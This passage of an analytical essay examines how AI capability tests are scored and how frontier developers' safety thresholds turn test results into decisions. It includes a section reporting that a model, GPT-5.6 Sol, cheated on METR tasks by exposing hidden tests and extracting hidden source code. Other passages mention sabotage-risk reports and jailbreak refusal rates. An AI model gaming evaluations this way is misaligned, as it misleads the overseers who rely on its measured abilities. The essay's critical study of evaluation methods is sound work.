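The formula can badly overstate how much retries help when p is an average over different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, had uneven results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its success rate on each of the mixed tasks was 50%, so that its average over all the tasks was also 50%. With ten attempts at each task, GPT-5 would solve about two thirds of them at least once, whereas the formula with p = 50% gives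 99.9%.

Counting one success as a pass makes sense when the user can recognise a success and loses little by failing. Someone trying to break into a server usually knows whether it worked, although a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Someone who asks ten times for a way to make a toxin gets ten different recipes and may have no safe way to tell which is right. A benchmark's scorer identifies the successful attempt, but a real user may be unable to.

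### Partial credit and sudden jumps

Suppose one model always completes 24 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and another completes all 32 in half its attempts but only 4 in the other half. If only complete attempts earn credit, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%. If every step earns a point, the first scores 75% and the second 56%. At a cutoff of 50%, both models pass when steps are counted, but only the second passes when only complete attempts count.

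Giving credit only for a completed attack reflects the harm more closely in this case, because an attacker who stops at step 24 may never reach the data. Partial credit is more useful as a warning, because a developer who sees only zeros can't tell a model that fails at the first step from one that fails at the last, whose next version could complete the attack.

All-or-nothing scoring also led to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that larger language models had and small ones seemed to lack entirely. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps. If the answer to a sum has ten digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole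 answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at producing individual digits, but its score on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 family models by the number of wrong symbols, most of the sharp rise disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable all-or-nothing metric.

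Later work narrowed this conclusion. Wei answered that people who ask for a sum want the right answer, so exact scoring measures what they care about. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics, so partial credit removes only some of the jumps.

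A developer faces the same problem however the dispute over emergence is settled. If a cutoff requires 50% of whole answers to be right, a model that gets 90% of digits right clearly fails, and one that gets 95% right clearly passes. A developer who looked only at whole answers would have seen the first model score 35% and might have expected more time before a model passed.

### Faulty tests

A scorer can also be wrong. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its suite, after removing 15 of the original 170 tasks and revising 53 others (METR, 2026). Some revisions only changed the estimated human time, but METR had generally found that a task's description was confusing, that a model could easily get the points without doing the work, or that the scoring program contained errors.

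A model looks weaker than it is when a test rejects correct work, and stronger than it is when the test accepts a shortcut.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every solution that differed from the one their writers had in mind, a perfect programmer would score about 84% and fail at a cutoff of 90%. A model that had seen the expected solutions in training could score higher, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks.

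The audit started from tasks that models failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the tasks that models passed. An audit of failures alone can therefore only raise the score. A developer who fears underestimating a model might accept that, but anyone who wants an accurate score has to check some of the successes too.

METR's revision added 73 tasks and moved to different evaluation software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so with a three-hour cutoff it would have failed on the old suite and passed on the new one. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 changed less, from 289 to 320 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

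The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

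METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column adds an invented cutoff of 40 hours, about one working week.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Cutoff of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | fail |
| leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | pass |
| count it as success | over 270 hours | none given | pass |

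The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, although the model did the same things in each case. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Time horizons are so sensitive to the scoring rule because the fitted curves can be very flat. With the slope calculated for Opus 4.5, raising the log-odds of success by one at every task length, which would turn a 50% success rate into 73%, multiplies the time horizon by 5.5.

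METR usually counts cheating as failure. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, and the human time for the task doesn't measure how hard the shortcut was to find. A person might need ten hours to write a program and ten minutes to find the file with the answer. But the model may have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate its ability. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have given a higher score under the same rule.

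Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated skews the data, because the cheating wasn't random. METR lost all its data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is over five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success is hard to defend when measuring a time horizon, but it could be reasonable when measuring something else. A model that breaks out of a test environment to read hidden source code has shown some skill at attacking computers. A developer with a capability threshold for cyberattacks should count that as evidence, even though the attempt is no evidence that the model can write the program it was asked for.

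All three values also depend on how much cheating METR caught. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any undetected cheating counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

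### Too few long tasks

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't do to estimate the model's time horizon. If a model succeeded at every task, the data would not show where its success starts to fall, and the best-fitting time horizon would be infinite.

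The original suite had 14 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31, but METR measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original suite, points out that with only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon substantially. It adds that many of these tasks are security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which companies train their models on anyway. A company that wanted a higher estimate could buy more training material of the same kind.

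By a rough calculation, 31 tasks are too few to clearly separate two models whose time horizons differ by a factor of four. If all the tasks took 8 hours and the curve had the slope calculated for Opus 4.5, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 60% of them, and a model with a time horizon of 64 hours at 77%. If a model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the standard error of the score is about 9 percentage points, so the two scores are less than two standard errors apart.

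The published intervals are about as wide as this suggests. The additional tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She still revised her forecasts, because she had not expected a time horizon of about 24 hours until the end of the year. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by Lee, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

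In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A developer could still have used the result to check a cutoff of 10 hours, but not to determine whether the model had reached a cutoff of 40 hours.

Marcus thinks the worry about saturation is misplaced, because the same tasks are still hard enough to test models at 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%. Mythos Preview's estimate of 4 hours at that level is well within the suite's range, and METR had far more tasks of about that length. At 95%, the shortage of long tasks matters less, but faulty tasks matter much more. A stricter success rate also postpones saturation by only a few doublings, and a developer whose cutoff refers to 50% can't change it to 80% just because the test is easier to run that way.

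### Work that a program can't score

METR's suite contains only tasks that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes the suite unrealistic, and quotes the 2025 paper's own list of differences from ordinary work: none of the tasks involve dealing with other agents, few tightly limit resources such as money or computing time, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times came from a small and biased sample of people.

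The human sample matters as much as the tasks. In a METR comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for the whole suite, Opus 4.5's 289 minutes would equal 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's time, and the model would fail a one-hour cutoff even at 50%. METR says its times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

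Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on less messy tasks of the same length, but were improving at a similar rate on both. METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the work. A program may test whether new code gives the right output but not whether anyone else could maintain it.

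Figures from inside AI companies show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

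By these estimates, the 50% time horizon for real research at OpenAI was still somewhat below two to four hours in October, while METR had put Mythos Preview above 16 hours on its own tasks that spring. Naam calculates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so it also depends on a scoring decision about which failures to count against the model.

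Naam says time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations use a general index of AI ability because METR hadn't measured the newest models. Some of the gap may also come from comparing the models with different groups of people. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, and contractors would take 5 to 18 times as long, the ratio for OpenAI falls from 33 to between about 2 and 7. That would still be enough to change the verdict at many cutoffs.

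METR published its own response to these problems on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite has more open-ended and much longer tasks than the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on programming.

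Two of the new tasks have no answer that a simple program could check. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

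METR's researchers are well placed to judge whether an evaluation would be useful to them, but other experts might apply a stricter or looser standard, so a cutoff based on such scores would have to specify the judges. "Useful" is also all-or-nothing, so a count of useful designs would be zero whether the models' proposals were hopeless or needed one more day of a researcher's work.

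## From test scores to a developer's decision

A capability threshold restrains a developer only if somebody compares the model with it and acts on the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for doing this. In all three, the developer names an outcome it fears and describes in words an ability that would make that outcome much more likely. It then tests for the ability, decides whether the model has it, and applies safeguards if so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that most of them set thresholds to compare with evaluation results. The numbers in this process are mostly in the tests, and the other steps depend largely on judgement.

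### Thresholds in words

The risks covered in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include a catastrophic attack with a chemical or biological weapon. For known types of weapon, a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use one. Anthropic doesn't define how much help is significant.

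The threshold for new types of weapon is more specific. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists in the field. According to the footnotes, there might be hundreds of such specialists, the team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that date, a developer could argue that each new model adds little to what last year's model could do. But none of these details is a test score, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide. Its own experts draft the risk assessment, and the final decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

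OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical capability, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends the safeguards. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations.

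Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a "holistic" assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

| Developer | Operative words | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" | how much better people do with the model |
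| OpenAI | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | how many systems, and how well protected |
| OpenAI | "sufficiently minimized" | how much risk may remain |
| Google DeepMind | "risk acceptability" | how much risk is acceptable |

### The Opus 4 planning trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 added filters against weapons-related requests and better protection against theft. The policy allowed Anthropic to release a model with ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

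One indicator was a controlled trial that Anthropic describes in the model's system card, its report on the model's tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4.

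Anthropic divided each assisted average by the control average to get the uplift, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52.) Under the cutoffs it had set, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

No model could have reached the upper cutoff against this control group. A score can't be higher than 100%, so

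uplift ≤ 100% / control score,

and with a control score of 25% the limit is 4. A perfect plan from every assisted participant would still have fallen short of 5.

| Control score | Highest possible uplift | Score needed for 2.8 | Score needed for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | impossible | impossible |

Anthropic had an alternative upper cutoff, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, a model couldn't meet it either, because the control group scored 25%, which left at most 75 points to gain. The two versions of the upper cutoff coincide when the control group scores exactly 20% and the assisted group scores 100%. If the control group scores above 20%, a model can't meet either version.

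The unreachable cutoff made no difference to Opus 4, whose 2.53 was far below even 4. But it meant the trial could only clear a model or leave it in doubt, never show significant additional risk. A worse problem, described in the last row of the table, would arise if the control group did well because the participants were abler or Deloitte graded more generously. Every model's ratio would then be below 2.8 and look acceptable, however good the model's advice. A cutoff on a ratio therefore needs a stated range of control scores for which it is valid.

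Opus 4's uplift was also below 2.8, so a tester who only compared it with the lower cutoff would have called the risk acceptable. Anthropic instead judged the result close enough that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3". The small groups support this decision. The control and Opus 4 averages each had a spread of ±13 points. If those are standard deviations between participants, and each group had nine people, a 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the cutoff. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the cutoff, which fits Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar. If the ±13 points are instead standard errors of the averages, the trial could not have ruled out ASL-3 for either model.

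Other details of the trial suggest less danger than the 63% score does. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and a rubric that awards points step by step can give 63% to a plan that would never work. Anthropic also calls written plans a substantially weaker proxy for a real attempt, which requires materials, persistence and practical skill. It says it kept a similar cutoff anyway, to be conservative.

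### Combining indicators that disagree

The trial was one of several indicators for the ASL-3 threshold, and the others pointed in different directions.

| Indicator | Cutoff | Claude Opus 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | uplift of 2.8 and 5 | 2.53 | below both |
| Long virology task 1 | 50% and 80% | 83% | above both |
| Long virology task 2 | 50% and 80% | 72% | between them |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | above 22.1% | above |
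| Weapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | below |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | human level on all four | human level on three | below |

Opus 4 would have crossed the capability threshold if one indicator above its upper cutoff were enough, but not if most indicators had to be above theirs. Anthropic set no such rule and weighed the results together. It gave little weight to the image questions because even its older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts on them, and it considered the knowledge questions unreliable because people graded them by hand.

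A small change in the protocol would change several cells in the table. The 83% is the best result out of five attempts. The models answered the laboratory questions without search or bioinformatics tools. Opus 4 failed that indicator only because it read scientific figures much worse than people do, and it would have passed if the threshold had required human level on three of the four question sets.

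Experts from Deloitte also questioned the models for three days, and Anthropic asked them for a detailed written assessment without setting a cutoff. The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. An expert who talks to a model can notice a dangerous ability that none of the prepared questions cover, although another expert might describe the same conversation as less worrying.

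*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines whether tests like these show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. A precise score doesn't show this, because it gives no evidence about what happens after the plan is written.

### Crossed, ruled out, or neither

A developer can rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold if even the highest plausible estimate of its ability is below the threshold. The model has crossed the threshold if even the lowest plausible estimate is at or above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

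Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat an inconclusive result like a crossed threshold, because a model that might have crossed the threshold isn't "sufficiently far away" from it. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and, in a statement that Ho and Berg quote, called this a "precautionary and provisional action". The safeguards therefore don't establish that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic could have removed them without contradicting itself if it had later found better evidence that the model couldn't provide such help.

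The burden of proof also changes a developer's reasons to test well. A small test rarely proves anything, so a developer that must add safeguards only if a test proves danger can save money by running a small one. If the developer must instead prove safety before releasing without safeguards, a small test will usually leave it having to pay for them. Requiring proof of safety works only if the developer reports the uncertainty honestly. A developer could present an inconclusive trial as proof of safety by reporting that its result of 2.53 was below the cutoff of 2.8 and leaving out the spread.

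Precaution means that some models will get safeguards they don't need. OpenAI warned that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and stop it, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The monitoring also requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

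### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI has taken the same kind of precaution in cybersecurity. It launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it treated as High in that field, without first having to establish that the model was High. Six months later it took a similar precaution at the next level up.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and write working attacks that use them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. It immediately tightened its security,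 started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence".

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

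Those benchmarks alone could not show whether Astra had reached the threshold, because they used known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. In the expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also found several new flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system.

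This is strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of thing the threshold describes. It is less clear whether Astra can do it in "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's published account describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. Someone had to judge that success on two difficult targets would carry over to others. That judgement looks reasonable given Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range, although that network had no human defenders.

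The change from "cannot rule out" to Critical had a limited effect on how OpenAI handled Astra, because the company had already tightened security and slowed development in August. OpenAI still released Astra, judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers.

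"Sufficiently" is again a judgement. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user tried ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. OpenAI has other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen conversations and teams that look for misuse afterwards, so these figures don't give the chance of a successful attack. Nobody outside the company can tell from them how much remaining risk OpenAI would have considered too high.

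### Early warnings

A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold may have no safeguards ready. One remedy is to act on a lower score. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to alert it before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. In the second version of its framework, it called the score that triggers the alert an "alert threshold".

Like a guard band, an early-warning cutoff provides a margin, but it allows for growth in ability before the next test rather than for error in measuring one model. A developer needs both margins, and they are added together.

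Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a margin of this second kind. It was a sixfold buffer in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to 600 units of effective compute, and the developer sets the alert at 100 units and tests every time effective compute has grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model is just under 100 units at one test and just under 400 at the next. The second test triggers the alert, and the developer has until effective compute grows by another factor of 1.5 to finish its safeguards. If it tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could go from 99 units to 792 between tests and pass the threshold unnoticed.

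It is hard to know that the threshold corresponds to 600 units and not 200. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. In it, the company admitted that its evaluations in one field hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Poor elicitation delays the alert. If it makes a model with 300 units perform like one with 90, an alert set at 100 doesn't go off.

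Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the 2024 revision and asked for informal estimates of future progress. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Both changes have sensible reasons, but together they give a model more time to improve between assessments and leave no fixed margin to allow for that improvement.

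In April 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, counts them among the main improvements in the new version of the framework.

### When the tests for ruling out saturate

Easy tests are useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A model that can't answer textbook questions about virology is unlikely to guide anyone through the laboratory work, so a developer can use a low score to rule out that risk with little testing. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and each pass removes a reason to think the model is safe without showing that it is dangerous.

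The virology questions with images had reached this point by May 2025, and ExploitBench reached it with Astra. The Opus 4 system card describes a third case, a set of "creative biology" questions. The security organisation that wrote them expected human experts to score about 10%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 already averaged 41%. Since nobody knew which score would be worrying, Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 and took a similar result as weak evidence that the new model was no more dangerous. Opus 4 averaged 45%, which Anthropic considered comparable. It scored 81% when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right.

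Comparing a new model with an older one is safe only while the reference model stays the same. Suppose each new model may score 4 points more than its predecessor and still count as comparable. After five models, the score could rise from 41% to 61% even though each model counted as comparable to the one before it. Anthropic recognized this danger and refused to treat the questions as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4, the next threshold up. It has made similar comparisons since. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and kept the same ASL-3 protections.

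A developer can replace a saturated test with a harder one, as OpenAI did with its 20 new flaws, but harder tests take longer to build and run. It can also rely more on people's opinions. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was due whether or not Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so the decision to write it didn't depend on the subjective assessment.

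### Bright lines or graded judgement

In its first policy, Anthropic made a firm commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. People who favour such commitments want outsiders to be able to predict what a developer will do and check whether it did it.

Anthropic has since loosened both parts of the commitment. In October 2024, it loosened the link between test scores and verdicts by no longer specifying in advance which evaluations would count and instead requiring an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In February 2026, it loosened the link between verdicts and actions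 by dropping the general promise to pause and no longer listing the exact safeguards for future levels, which it had come to consider "overly rigid".

Anthropic's main argument for the second change is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to match its competitors' safety if they all have strong measures, and to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds, and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

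*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. This is a fair point about what the old text allowed, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that breaks a clear promise has to explain itself publicly, while one that promised only a strong argument can usually find an argument.

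The Opus 4 trial supports arguments both for and against binding cutoffs. If Anthropic had bound itself to the numbers, it would have treated an uplift of 2.53 as acceptable, and the upper cutoff could never have triggered anything. Because it was free to use its judgement, Anthropic could correct for a badly chosen number, and it did so in the cautious direction. But the same freedom would have let the company explain away an uplift of 3. Readers can find the mistake in the upper cutoff only because Anthropic published the cutoffs and the scores, which is a good reason to publish numbers even when they aren't binding.

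OpenAI's recent conduct shows that a company can restrain itself without a numerical cutoff, even when restraint sets it back. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and delayed parts of Astra's release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. These decisions are easy to observe afterwards but hard to predict, and nobody can check whether OpenAI should also have paused at other times.

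In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi raises another weakness of clear thresholds. OpenAI's framework covers only named, measurable dangers, so a model that is dangerous in an unlisted way crosses no threshold, however strict the cutoffs are. Graded judgement can take such a danger into account if the people judging are willing to look for it.

Outside reviewers could make a developer's judgement easier to check. The assessment of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must get an independent review if the report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 had not crossed it, so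 by the company's own assessment a report on that model wouldn't require a review, although the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one. A separate reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

A common numerical scale would also let outsiders check developers' decisions. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI wants to define these levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations.

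Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't saturate like a test with a top score of 100%. But like a flash point, it depends on how it is measured, including which text is used and how the software divides it into tokens. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values from different companies are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

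## A disputed case: Anthropic's factor of two

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and one way to reach it is for progress to run at twice the ordinary pace. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it was below that level, and on 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. The main published estimate from the months between was a factor of 1.9.

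Anthropic tracks this speed because a model that does much of the coding and experimenting helps produce the next model sooner, and the next model can then do even more. Each round leaves people less time to check a new model before it helps build another, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If it underestimates the speed-up, it may not have those protections when it needs them.

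### What has to double

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which is the disputed one, is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. Doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace.

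Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It distinguishes doubling this pace from doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run.

It must be plausible that automated research or engineering by AI, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, though not necessarily all of it. Anthropic must also think the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. This excludes a spurt that is already fading, but the faster pace needn't have lasted for any fixed time.

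Anthropic had described a stricter standard in April 2026, when it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its progress was well short of a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling". That phrase most naturally means that AI alone has to double the pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so the April phrase may not describe the test Anthropic applied later.

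### From "not yet" to "plausible"

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

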